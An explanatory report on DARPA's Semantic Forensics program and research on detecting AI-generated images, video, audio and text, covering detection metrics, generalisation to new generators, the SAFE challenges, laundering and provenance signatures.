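# DARPA's Semantic Forensics program and the race between media generators and detectors: limits and record

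## What SemaFor set out to do, and three views on whether detection can keep up

Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US Department of Defense. Between 2020 and September 2024, its research teams wrote software to detect AI-generated and manipulated media, trace where it came from, and judge whether its makers meant harm. Most earlier forensic tools measured traces in pixels or sound samples that people cannot perceive. SemaFor's researchers were also meant to look for semantic errors, or errors in meaning, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or a caption that does not fit its photograph.

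SemaFor followed Media Forensics (MediFor), a program that covered images and video and ran from 2016 to 2020. Matt Turek, a computer vision researcher, took over MediFor in 2018, designed SemaFor, and ran it until 2022. He said in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that MediFor was motivated partly by Photoshop rather than AI. Its researchers wanted to score the integrity of every image or video so that a computer could sort a large collection and list the most suspicious items first.

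SemaFor had three tasks. Detection means deciding whether a piece of media is synthetic or altered. Attribution means inferring which tool, person or organization it came from. *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, Turek's (2019) slides for companies and universities that might bid for the work, describes attribution more narrowly as checking a claimed source, such as whether an article really comes from the newspaper named on it. Characterization means judging why someone made or altered the media, especially whether the purpose was malicious. The program used "analytic" to mean a single algorithm that scores media on one of these tasks.

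DARPA (2021) announced that four teams, led by the company Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley, would write the analytics. Lockheed Martin was to combine their scores and evidence in a prototype for analysts, and PAR Government Systems was to run the tests, which Turek's plan scheduled every eight months. Other contractors played the adversary, including the chipmaker NVIDIA, which was to supply media generation algorithms so that the analytics would be tried on current fakes.

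### Generators, and why people speak of an arms race

When Turek drew up his plan, the best-known image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), a design that Ian Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014. Training a GAN takes two neural networks. One turns random numbers into images, such as faces, and the other distinguishes these synthetic images from real ones. Training adjusts the first network to make its images harder to detect, then adjusts the second to detect them better, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

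Diffusion models, which had largely displaced GANs in image generation by the middle of the program, are trained without an opposing network. Engineers add noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, usually guided by a written description. This process leaves different traces from a GAN's, so there is no particular reason to expect a detector trained on GAN images to work on diffusion images.

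Large multimodal models handle text, images and often sound in one system. A forger who once needed separate tools can now ask one model for both a news story and a picture to go with it. This matters for SemaFor because its analytics were supposed to find mismatches between text and picture, among other errors.

The generator in a GAN improves by defeating a built-in detector, and forgers can use a published detector the same way. Anyone with a copy can add it to the training of a new generator, or run a thousand fakes through it and keep those that pass. Even when no code is released, makers of generators can learn what to fix from a paper. SemaFor faced this dilemma because Turek wanted companies to build on its work. The program released some of its algorithms openly, which means forgers can download them too.

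### How researchers score a detector

To see how detectors are measured, suppose one scores each item from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more likely fake. Three fakes get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real photographs get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Flagging everything above 0.5 catches two of the three fakes, a true positive rate of 67 percent, and wrongly flags one of the three real photographs, a false alarm rate of 33 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes flagged and the share of real items passed. Both are two thirds here, so balanced accuracy is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

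AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. In the example, the fake has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 removes the false alarm and increases balanced accuracy to 0.83, but the AUC stays the same because it does not depend on the cutoff. A detector can therefore rank media well and still perform badly in use, for instance because its owner set the cutoff using old fakes and the new ones all score a little lower.

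Turek's target for the first phase was for the analytics to catch 80 percent of falsified media with a 10 percent false alarm rate. By the third phase, they were to catch 90 percent with a 5 percent false alarm rate. For comparison, he put human performance on deepfakes at 60 percent. He put existing image detectors at 80 percent with 10 percent false alarms, so the first-phase target required no improvement on images. The hard part was to do as well on whole news stories and social media posts.

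Even a system that meets the final target would flag mostly real posts if fakes were rare. In a set of 10,000 posts with 100 fakes, it would flag 90 of the fakes and 495 real posts, so about 15 percent of its flags would be right. That may be tolerable for an analyst who wants fewer posts to read, but it would be a poor basis for deleting posts automatically.

### The founding claim: one mistake is enough

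According to DARPA's program page, *SemaFor*, a forger can often use modest amounts of extra data, computing power or work on the algorithm to fool detectors that look for statistical fingerprints. The agency argued for the program on the grounds that meaning is much harder to fake, because a generator that learns only from data copies how things look and has no separate check on whether they make sense. Its standard example was a GAN-generated face with mismatched earrings, each convincing on its own.

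DARPA argued from this that if defenders have a broad enough set of inconsistency detectors, a forger has to "get every semantic detail correct", while the defender needs to find only one error, or very few. Each new analytic makes the forger's task harder. When DARPA announced the teams, Turek called the difficulty of getting all the semantics right "a critical weakness in automated media generators". He thought it would be worst for forgers who wanted to fabricate whole events, with text, pictures and sound that all had to agree.

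His slides work through such a case. A story dated April 1, 2019, and attributed to a news agency, "NewsWire", and a reporter, Bob Smith, describes a vast and violent crowd that gathered at the US Capitol on a rainy spring day to protest cuts in Social Security. An image, a video and an audio recording come with it. The system first compares the word "protest" with the other media and finds that they match. It then compares "violent group" and finds a mismatch, because in the recording a speaker thanks people for coming out on a "beautiful spring day" and the crowd cheers. In all, Turek counts mismatches in weather, behavior, location and topic.

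The system next checks attribution. Bob Smith covers technology and does not report on social events, the vocabulary suggests another author, and NewsWire uses images in a different style, so the claimed source is probably false. For characterization, the system combines these findings and labels the story "malicious" because the story has many inconsistencies, uses the word "violent" without support, and claims to come from a credible organization but doesn't match its work.

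The example illustrates what the program was after, because every photograph in the story might be genuine, and measuring pixels could not have revealed the mismatches. Finding them also requires a lot of outside knowledge, such as what Bob Smith usually writes about. A careless but honest newsroom could produce several of the same mismatches if the rain stopped, a speaker joked about the weather, or an editor picked an old picture of the Capitol. Turek saw part of this problem and asked bidders for ways to recognize when software had misread one of the media, since that would look like an inconsistency where there was none.

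A deeper problem than misreadings is that "one error is enough" applies to real media too, since people do wear mismatched earrings. As an illustration (the numbers are not DARPA's), suppose a system makes 20 independent checks, each of which always catches a real error and wrongly fires on 1 percent of correct details. If one alarm is enough to flag an item, the system flags 18 percent of authentic media. It flags 90 percent of fakes from a generator that gets each detail wrong 10 percent of the time, but only 33 percent if the generator's error rate is 1 percent. The asymmetry does favor the defender, but only when generators make semantic errors much more often than the checks make mistakes. They plainly did in 2021, but Turek was careful to say "currently", and it would take experiments to show whether the errors lasted.

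### Farid's warning that the generators are ahead

Hany Farid, who helped found digital forensics, has spent more than 20 years on the kind of evidence DARPA had in mind. Much of his method is physics and geometry, such as checking whether shadows point back to one light source and whether a reflection sits where a mirror would put it. The *Science* profile *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (Kupferschmidt, 2026), as excerpted by Longreads (2026), describes him as "engaged in an arms race with technology". According to its abstract, sophisticated AI fakes increasingly test these checks. So when Farid sounds worried, it bears on SemaFor's founding claim as well as on detectors of pixel traces.

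Between June and October 2026 he sounded very worried. "I feel like I'm going blind," he told the *New York Times*, in a profile summarized by PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). His research had found that most people could no longer tell real photographs, videos or voices from synthetic ones, and he had started to fail his own tests. In July he said on the radio that he no longer trusted his own eyes to verify an image or video, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). In October, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported his estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake.

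The claim that fakes now evade tools Farid built comes from the summary of the July broadcast in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). The claim is a paraphrase and doesn't specify a tool or an error rate. In the *Times* profile a month earlier, he told a class at Berkeley that he remained confident in his abilities. His concern was that each investigation is slow, while the half-life of an average social media post is under 90 seconds. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he said, because the public has made up its mind by then. A student in the class concluded that fakes are cheap, fast and reliable to make but costly to detect.

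That is the strongest form of his case, and it holds even if detectors are accurate. A forger can produce another hundred images while the analyst is still examining the first. He can also choose when to release them. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid pointed out that a forger can spend all day at home improving a file before releasing it. The defender first sees the file when everyone else does.

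The same interview shows that Farid has not given up on detection. He described looking for artifacts that many generators share, especially traces he expects to be able to measure even after a file has been recompressed or resized. He expects live video calls to be easier than files, because an impostor has to produce the fake in real time while the defender can wait five seconds and collect hundreds of frames. His main worry about such tools was false alarms. If the software flags everyone on a video call as fake, people will ignore it, as they ignore car alarms.

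Farid also has a commercial interest in deepfake detection. He co-founded GetReal, which specializes in it, as Maiberg (2026) noted in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*, and the company sells a product that monitors video calls. Alarm about fakes is good for such a company, though an admission that its founder's own tools can fail presumably is not. It is less clear whether SemaFor ever funded his research. He was on the Berkeley faculty for seven years before he returned to Dartmouth in 2026, according to Dartmouth College's *Hany Farid* (2013), a directory entry that the college has since updated. Berkeley led one of the four analytics teams, but DARPA's announcement lists the lead institutions and not their researchers, so the overlap does not establish that he received program money.

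### Origin and intent in place of real or fake

At CSIS in March 2024, Turek was asked whether authentication would stay ahead of generation, and he declined to predict. He said generative AI might become ubiquitous, and then "detecting whether something is generative AI or not isn't as useful." He said this was part of the reason SemaFor had included attribution and characterization from the start.

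The argument is a good one because the word "synthetic" is informative only as long as most honest media are not synthetic. Once advertisers, teachers and newspaper graphics desks use generators every day, a perfect detector would flag their work along with the propagandist's, and the flag would not help readers decide whom to believe. The detector would also miss a genuine photograph with a false date. Readers want to know who made an image and what they were trying to do, and this would still matter even if every picture on the internet had passed through a model.

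These questions are no easier, however. Characterization is supposed to find malicious purpose, which Turek called "super difficult to define" and thought was probably the hardest problem in the program. His 2019 slides define malicious intent as falsifying media to create a negative real-world reaction, for example by making a story more polarizing, but that definition would also cover much political satire. Attribution by forensic inference has the same weakness as detection, because a forger can try to remove or imitate the traces that an analytic uses to recognize a tool.

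Signed provenance records avoid that weakness because the maker of a piece of media identifies it at the outset, so no analyst has to infer its origin later. A camera or an editing program computes a short digest of the file, adds a statement of how the file was made, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes the file, the digest no longer matches it. The US National Security Agency made the case for such records in a January 2025 information sheet on Content Credentials, an open format for them. Better generators do not help a forger fake a signed record, which would require stealing a key or breaking the cryptography.

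A forger can remove the provenance record. The missing record proves nothing, because nearly every picture taken before the format existed lacks one too. A signature can verify who signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the scene was real. Someone could, for example, sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. Provenance therefore helps honest sources who want to be believed, but anonymous footage from a war zone still needs forensic analysis.

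### Where the views part

These positions agree more than their slogans suggest. DARPA granted from the outset that statistical detectors are fragile, and Farid still builds detectors. But the positions imply different outcomes, most clearly when a new generator appears. Under DARPA's founding argument, a semantic analytic should also work on generators its developers never saw, because a lighting error is an error whatever software made it. If Farid's more pessimistic remarks are right, the new generator will no longer make that error.

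Detection methods also have to work on files that have been altered. Compression and resizing can erase a faint trace in the pixels but leave mismatched earrings visible, which favors semantic methods unless the forger notices the earrings too. Farid is betting that some statistical traces can survive ordinary handling. Turek's alternative requires attribution to stay accurate. An analytic that names the right generator today is of little use if it gets the answer wrong after the next software update, or after someone launders the file to hide its origin.

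Accuracy figures do not settle whether a detector is useful. Turek designed SemaFor for analysts with a lot of media to sort, who can tolerate a slow system and a fair number of false alarms. Farid was talking about a public that makes up its mind in minutes. The program's analytics could work well for analysts and still fail the public completely, so it matters who eventually adopted them and for what purpose.

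## Do detectors recognize generators they were not trained on?

In 2022, when text-to-image diffusion models were reaching the public, SemaFor researchers Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues tested four existing detectors of GAN images on the new models' output (*On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*). The detectors did badly. Adding images from one diffusion model to the training data helped, but mainly with closely related models.

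### Where fingerprints come from

An image generator typically works on a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in stages to a full-size picture. At each stage the network fills in new pixels with the same learned filters, which leaves a repeating pattern too faint for people to see. To reveal it, Corvi and colleagues used denoising software to estimate the visible scene in each image, subtracted that scene, and averaged the remainders from 1,000 images by the same generator. Averaging cancels random noise but keeps the repeating pattern. A Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each frequency, then shows the pattern as bright peaks.

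The positions of the peaks depend on the network's layers and filter weights, so each design has its own fingerprint. The GANs had strong peaks, as did the diffusion models GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, which uses the same design as Latent Diffusion. Two other diffusion models, DALL-E 2 and ADM, had much weaker peaks.

The detection results showed the same pattern. The researchers trained the best of the four detectors on 362,000 images from a single GAN, ProGAN, and tested it on images resized and compressed much as a social network would. The detector was almost perfect on ProGAN images. On Stable Diffusion images its AUC was 0.94, but its accuracy was only 58 percent because the cutoff that suited ProGAN was wrong for the new images. On DALL-E 2 images its AUC was 0.64 and its accuracy was 50 percent, the same as guessing.

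Training the same detector on Latent Diffusion instead raised its accuracy on Stable Diffusion to 99.7 percent, but it scored only 53 percent on ADM and 50 percent on DALL-E 2, which are also diffusion models. The researchers then averaged the scores of the two trained versions and reset the cutoff using two real and two synthetic images for each generator. Mean accuracy rose from 65 to 88 percent, but accuracy on DALL-E 2 reached only 67 percent. Resetting the cutoff this way also requires knowing that the new generator exists and having sample images from it.

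*OmniAID* (2025) reports the same pattern for four older detectors trained on version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. They scored 96 percent or more on versions 1.4 and 1.5, but about 50 percent on both ADM, another diffusion model, and BigGAN, a GAN. Their accuracy therefore depended mainly on whether a generator resembled the training data, and the labels "GAN" and "diffusion" were only a rough guide to that.

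### The SAFE video challenge

Those results come from early detectors, and researchers had changed their training methods by 2025. The SAFE video challenge, held that year and sponsored by the Digital Safety Research Institute, was a stricter test because entrants never had access to the test data. They uploaded their software, and the organizers ran it on identical machines with no internet connection. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 600 submissions from 12 teams over 90 days.

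The synthetic clips came from 13 generators and the real ones from 21 sources, including wildlife cameras, lectures, dashcams, talk shows and footage from before the digital era. For ten of the generators, the organizers supplied a starting frame and a description taken from a real video, so that subject matter would not reveal which clips were synthetic. During the contest, teams could see their scores on six generators and about half of the real sources, all under anonymous names. The organizers withheld the other seven generators until the end.

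The winning team came from the University of Naples, as did most of the researchers behind the 2022 paper. Its detector had an AUC of 0.93 and a balanced accuracy of 0.86. The organizers' baseline, a detector trained on older video generators, had an AUC of 0.74. The top five teams' mean AUC fell from 0.94 on the generators with feedback to 0.84 on the withheld ones. The table gives the results for three leading teams that disclosed their training data.

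| Team | Generators in training data | AUC, generators with feedback | AUC, withheld generators | AUC after post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Naples | 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Politecnico di Milano | More than 45 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| DASH Lab, Sungkyunkwan University | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The drop from 0.94 to 0.84 probably overstates the value of feedback, because the withheld generators were also more unusual. One animates a talking person from an audio track, and another simulates indoor workplaces with output that looks like computer graphics. On a third withheld generator, Runway's Gen-4 Turbo, the teams had a mean AUC of 0.98. The Milan team's score fell least on the withheld group, which suggests that a broad training set helps, though its data may have included a few of the test generators.

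Unfamiliar real footage was also hard to classify. The Milan entry had an AUC of 0.49 on dashcam videos, so it was no better than chance at telling them from synthetic clips.

For a second task, the organizers altered a sample of the clips with 14 common operations, such as recompression, resizing, blurring and adding captions. Most of these changes were visually mild, but the winning AUC fell to 0.82. The top teams' average AUC was 0.88 on the unaltered sample, 0.77 after recompression with the widely used H.264 format, and 0.72 after adding noise. Refilming the clips from a screen with another camera reduced it to 0.62. The organizers had expected refilming to make fakes look real, but it also raised false alarms, because refilmed real clips got scores closer to those of synthetic ones.

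### How a detector can work after training on one generator

The Naples and Sungkyunkwan teams started from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained on a very large number of real images. The Milan team used a different image network, but all three teams made some of their training fakes by passing real footage through an autoencoder.

An autoencoder uses one network to compress a video into a much smaller set of numbers and another to reconstruct the video from them. Many current generators create such a set of numbers and then use the second network to turn it into video, which leaves traces in everything they produce. Running a real clip of a dog through the same autoencoder produces a clip of the same dog, in the same light, with the generator's traces added. A detector trained on such pairs can't rely on fakes tending to show different subjects, because the two clips in each pair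 differ only in the traces.

The Naples team had set out its method in *Seeing What Matters* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025), a paper with NVIDIA. The researchers trained a detector on one video generator, Pyramid Flow, and tested it on 15 others. With ordinary training, average balanced accuracy on four of them was 71 percent. Using reconstructed real videos as the training fakes raised it to 88 percent. The researchers then replaced some frequency bands in those fakes with the same bands from the matching real videos, to make the detector rely on fine diagonal patterns that survive video compression. Accuracy on the four generators rose to 92 percent, and the average over all 15 was 94 percent. The best competing detector, which was trained on ten generators, reached 84 percent.

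These diagonal traces also appeared in NOVA, a generator that does not use the usual diffusion process for whole videos. Different companies' products can share the kind of step that leaves the trace, which may explain why the Sungkyunkwan team's detector, trained on one generator, Wan 2.2, reached an AUC of 0.99 on both Runway's Gen-4 Turbo and Google's Veo 2. But the detector's AUC was only 0.62 on two of the withheld generators, so the trace is not universal. Corvi and colleagues warned in 2025 that detectors might need retraining for a generator built on entirely different principles.

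In the same paper, one competing detector, MM-Det, had a balanced accuracy of 42 percent, worse than guessing. The researchers blame its original training data, in which most fakes were in one compression format and the real videos in another. A detector can score very well on such data by recognizing the format. After retraining on Pyramid Flow, MM-Det reached 72 percent.

The Naples team scored 94 percent on tests it designed itself, and its SAFE entry, which used a larger version of the method, scored 86 percent on hidden data. An eight-point drop is modest for this field and is good evidence that detectors can now recognize many generators they were not trained on, which the 2022 detectors mostly could not do.

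### What the winning rates would mean on a platform

The winning entry caught 84 percent of synthetic videos and wrongly flagged 12 percent of real ones. Those rates are close to Turek's first-phase target for SemaFor, although his target was for a wider mix of media. If a platform ran this detector on a million videos and 1 percent of them were synthetic, the detector would correctly flag 8,400 of the 10,000 synthetic videos but also wrongly flag 118,800 of the 990,000 real ones. Only about 7 percent of the flagged videos would be synthetic.

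The second task is more realistic because most videos on a platform have been processed in some way. Its winner caught 66 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 18 percent of real videos. The same calculation gives 6,600 correct flags and 178,200 false ones, so under 4 percent of the flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumed share of fakes. If half of the videos were synthetic, as Farid estimated for widely viewed online content, about 88 percent of the flags on unprocessed videos would be correct. If only 1 percent were synthetic, a detector that caught 84 percent of fakes would need a false alarm rate of about 0.85 percent for even half its flags to be correct. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no entry could operate at false alarm rates below 1 percent, and concluded that internet-scale detection would still flood users with false alarms.

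### Did semantic errors last?

SemaFor's founding argument depended on generators continuing to make semantic errors. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues cited Farid's findings that diffusion images had inconsistent shadows and reflections because the models had no explicit three-dimensional description of the scene, but they expected newer models to overcome this soon. By 2025 the Naples group thought that visible errors might "soon disappear altogether", and the SAFE organizers wrote that traditional semantic markers increasingly fail on new generators.

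These are expert judgments, and none of the three papers counted semantic errors over time. The Naples researchers also build detectors of statistical traces, so they have a professional reason to prefer that approach. Still, their judgment agrees with Farid's recent worries, and few people in the field, if any, seem to expect errors like mismatched earrings to return.

SemaFor's person-of-interest models, a kind of semantic analytic, depend much less on the generator's mistakes. Wil Corvey, a former SemaFor program manager, co-wrote an article describing them in *AI Collaboration & Partnership*, a 2025 issue of the National Security Agency's technical journal, The Next Wave. Each model covers one public figure. Software tracks the person's facial movement in authentic video as action units, which are basic muscle movements such as raising the inner eyebrows or tightening the lips. The model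 learns how the person's face usually moves and can then score a suspect video by how well its movements match.

Training requires only real footage, so a new generator does not automatically make the model out of date. A fake with perfect lighting and skin can still move like someone else. This method is probably the best surviving version of DARPA's idea, but it is narrow. Each public figure needs a separate model and enough authentic video to train it, and the method cannot help with a stranger's face, a burning building or a forged receipt. A forger could also train a generator on the same public footage until it copied the person's habits. The article gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often the models wrongly reject real footage of a politician who is tired or ill.

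### Images from the newest models

Still images from 2025 and 2026 have been harder for detectors than the SAFE videos. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors, as released, on 126,600 images from 26 generators of those two years and an equal number of real images. Accuracy ranged from 39 to 55 percent, even for detectors published in 2026. Ten of the 15 correctly labeled more than 96 percent of the real images but caught fewer than 10 percent of the synthetic ones.

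This is a worse failure than the one in 2022. The earlier detectors often still ranked fakes above real photographs, so a new cutoff could make them usable. On the new images, most of the rankings were barely better than chance, and moving the cutoff would do little. Ding and colleagues then trained a small detector on 5 percent of the collection, and it reached 88.5 percent on the rest, so the new generators clearly still leave traces. But the training images came from the same 26 generators as the test images. The result therefore measures how well a detector can catch up after a generator is released, and is little evidence of how well it would recognize images from the next generator.

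*REALIS* (2026) found a smaller decline. Its detectors had an average AUC of 0.86 on the ordinary test images and about 0.75 on images from a harder "Expert" group of generators. Images from the open-source and proprietary generators in that group were about equally hard to detect.

Large multimodal models also widen the range of things people can fake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, used two of them, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, to make receipts, web pages and news posts as well as ordinary scenes. These models render text well and leave weaker traces than earlier generators, and existing detectors did worse on their output than on older benchmarks. Local edits are especially hard to detect. If someone asks a model to change one figure on a real receipt, the evidence may be confined to a few characters. The researchers showed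 one such edit to another multimodal model, which failed to identify the fake.

The composition of a detector's training set matters more than the number of generators in it. *SSAFE* (2026) trained detectors on different sets and tested them on recent smartphone and stock photographs and on the output of 28 generators. A detector trained on a set with 35 generators and 50,000 images caught every image from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, but it accepted only 29.7 percent of the real photographs as real, so its perfect score is not useful. A detector trained on 10,000 carefully chosen images from eight generators caught 94.2 percent of the GPT-Image-1 images and accepted 98.3 percent of the real photographs.

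Adding other kinds of forgery to a detector's training data can also lower its performance on the original kind. Du, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can We Build a Monolithic Model for Fake Image Detection?*, which covered face swaps, fully synthetic images, local edits and forged documents. These forgeries leave traces that have little in common. For example, a detector of face swaps might rely on the edge where one face joins another, which a forged invoice doesn't have.

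### Benchmark scores and media from the wild

Papers on new detectors continue to report scores in the mid-90s. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, for example, raised average accuracy on public collections of synthetic images from 93.6 to 96.3 percent by suppressing information about what the images show. Many detectors start from large pretrained models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and therefore sorts images by their content. The researchers concluded that when the traces of an unfamiliar generator are faint, the detector falls back on this sorting, so its result depends on the person or object in the picture.

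*DetectZoo* (2026) reran 15 image detectors and mostly reproduced their high published scores on older benchmarks. But all 15 did much worse on Chameleon, a collection of unusually realistic synthetic images, and many scored close to chance.

The clearest comparison is in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, for which Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Three open-source image detectors had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 on the data in their original papers, but between 0.52 and 0.56 on this collection. Video detectors fell from an average of 0.93 to 0.55, and audio detectors from nearly 1 to 0.51.

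The collection is harder than an average day's uploads because people tend to submit items they can't judge for themselves. The test is fair for journalists and intelligence analysts, who would want to check suspicious items like these, but the results don't show that the detectors fail on almost all media.

Retraining on 60 percent of the collection raised the best accuracy on the remainder to 75 percent for video, 86 percent for audio and 69 percent for images. The best commercial detectors reached 78, 89 and 82 percent. Chandra and colleagues estimated that human forensic analysts are at least 90 percent accurate, but they inferred this from how often their own labelers agreed, and labelers can agree on a wrong answer. The commercial audio result is also somewhat inflated, because the labelers had consulted commercial detectors for some of the difficult recordings.

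The labelers traced original sources where they could, and they also looked for semantic errors such as lips out of sync with speech, impossible anatomy and implausible situations. Such errors were evidently still common enough in 2024 to be worth looking for.

Retrained open-source detectors performed nearly as well as the commercial ones on video and audio, and the researchers suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their training data. If so, a customer is paying largely for the vendor's collection of recent fakes and would need to know how often the vendor updates it.

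## Do detection and attribution survive alteration and deliberate evasion?

A detector that recognizes media from a new generator can still fail if someone changes the file. Most changes are innocent. Social networks compress and resize uploads, and users crop pictures, add captions and repost them. Laundering can involve similar changes, made to hide that the media is synthetic. In an adversarial attack, someone uses the detector's outputs or code to find small changes that reverse its classification.

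Ordinary processing weakens statistical artifacts because they consist mostly of fine detail. Compression discards detail that people barely notice, and resizing blends neighboring pixels, which blurs or moves the repeating patterns. Laundering can also add traces that detectors associate with authentic media, such as the sound of a real place, which mask the generator's own traces. A computed attack may change the detector's score without removing the artifact. Detectors add up a very large number of small measurements, so many coordinated changes, each too slight to see or hear, can have a large combined effect.

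### The SAFE audio challenge

The SAFE audio challenge, described in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025), tested detectors on laundered speech. It used hidden test data and was run much like the SAFE video challenge. In the first round, 12 teams made more than 700 submissions. Each entry had to label every clip real or generated, so a badly chosen cutoff lowered its score.

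The test set had 200 clips from each of 21 real sources, including podcasts, phone calls, old radio programs and digitized cassettes, in six languages. It also had 200 clips from each of 13 text-to-speech models. The paper's abstract gives 17 models, but its tables list 13, which matches the total of 2,600 synthetic clips.

For the first task, the organizers left all clips unaltered and set the difficulty so that two detectors from SemaFor each had a balanced accuracy of 0.83. For the second, they applied 18 common operations, such as compression and resampling, to the synthetic clips. For the third, they laundered the synthetic clips in four ways, chosen because they most degraded the performance of the organizers' own benchmark detectors. The table shows the results for the winning team, from Politecnico di Milano.

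| Task | Fakes caught | Real clips passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | 79% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Processed synthetic speech | 67% | 93% | 0.80 |
| Laundered synthetic speech | 39% | 92% | 0.66 |

No other team reached 0.83 on unaltered speech. A team from Purdue University, which had led one of SemaFor's analytics teams, came second with 0.77 and fell to 0.55 on laundered speech. The organizers had adjusted the test so that SemaFor's two detectors would score 0.83, so this comparison does not show that those detectors were the second best in the field.

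A team from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology nearly matched the winner on laundered speech, scoring 0.65. Its detector caught 55 percent of the fakes but wrongly flagged 24 percent of the real clips. An analyst choosing between the two detectors would have to accept either many missed fakes or many false alarms.

Because the organizers altered only the synthetic clips, the scores fell mostly because detectors missed more fakes. The contest did not measure how often a detector would flag a genuine recording altered in the same way. In the SAFE video challenge, where the organizers altered real clips too, refilming also raised false alarms. If that happens with speech, accuracy on an ordinary mix of recordings would be lower than the scores in the table.

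Processing sometimes made fakes easier to catch. The winner scored 0.95 on clips that had passed through one neural codec, a compression program that uses a neural network to rebuild the sound. The organizers think this is because such codecs resemble the last stage of many speech generators. The detector might also flag real voices sent through the same codec, but the organizers put no real clips through it. But simulated phone audio reduced the winner's score to 0.71, which is a concern because victims of phone fraud hear the caller's voice in that form.

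The winner also raised false alarms on some untouched recordings. Its score on an Arabic speech corpus implies that it wrongly flagged about 55 percent of those clips, compared with 5 percent of real clips overall.

### Retraining and training on altered files

The Milan team reached 0.87 only after repeated feedback. Its first submission scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, and no team's first submission reached 0.65. During the contest, teams could see their scores on seven of the speech models and ten of the real sources. Retraining clearly helped, but a detector would not score 0.87 on its first try at a new collection. Trapeznikov and colleagues point out that users in the real world may not have correct answers to retrain from.

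A text detector may need only a few examples of a new model's output. In The Next Wave, Nicholas Andrews and colleagues describe training a network on Reddit comments by a million users to place texts by the same author close together. Given a few samples of a new language model's writing, the software measures how close a suspect text is to them.

The researchers compared detectors by their AUC at false alarm rates of 1 percent or less. Their own detector scored 0.89, although it had learned its measure of style entirely from human writing, and an off-the-shelf detector scored 0.60. The method is easy to update once someone has samples from the new model.

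Detectors are usually defended against ordinary processing by training them on altered files. In *AI-generated Image Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) made image detectors more robust by training them on copies that were compressed, blurred, noisy, or changed in brightness or contrast. On three kinds of alteration missing from the training, accuracy still averaged about 85 percent, only a few points lower than on untouched images.

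Researchers can also train a detector on computed attacks. Guo and colleagues did not try this because of the computation it requires, but they cite earlier work in which such training forced attackers to make larger changes. Those changes were still small, so Guo and colleagues considered the defense insufficient.

### Combining detectors and copies

SemaFor's prototype showed the results of several analytics side by side, which gave analysts more confidence in them, according to The Next Wave. How much this improves accuracy depends on whether the analytics make the same mistakes. Suppose three detectors each perform like the SAFE winner, catching 39 percent of laundered clips and wrongly flagging 8 percent of real ones. If their errors are independent, flagging every clip that at least one detector flags would catch 77 percent of the fakes and wrongly flag 22 percent of the real clips.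 If all three miss the same fakes, the second and third detectors won't catch any that the first missed.

The SAFE results suggest that the detectors make at least partly different errors. On speech that had gone through several rounds of compression, Purdue's detector scored 0.79 and Milan's 0.67. On the neural codec where Milan's detector did best, it scored 0.95 and Purdue's scored 0.63. The winning entry combined three networks, but it also had the broadest training data of the teams that disclosed theirs, so its lead can't be credited to the combination alone.

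Defenders can also combine evidence from the many online copies of a viral image. A detector may label one copy fake and another real. In *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of real and synthetic images overlap more after each round of reposting, so they developed a method that gives less weight to degraded copies.

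Their software first estimates each copy's quality. It then uses two bell curves, based on earlier examples, for the detector scores of real and fake images at that quality. It replaces the copy's raw score with the logarithm of the ratio of the fake curve's height to the real curve's height at that score. It adds the results for all copies and classifies the image as fake if the total is positive.

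In an example with invented numbers, a copy gets a raw score of 1. At high quality, real images average −2 and fakes +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the corrected score is 4. At low quality, the averages are −0.2 and +0.2, so the same raw score becomes 0.4, and the degraded copy still counts but only a tenth as much.

The researchers tested the method with six detectors, first on simulated reposts and then on 9,646 copies of 162 images that had gone viral. In the simulation, the method raised average balanced accuracy to 82 percent, from 71 percent for one random copy. On the viral images it raised accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, and five of the six detectors improved. Averaging the scores of all copies gave 63 percent, no better than picking one at random.

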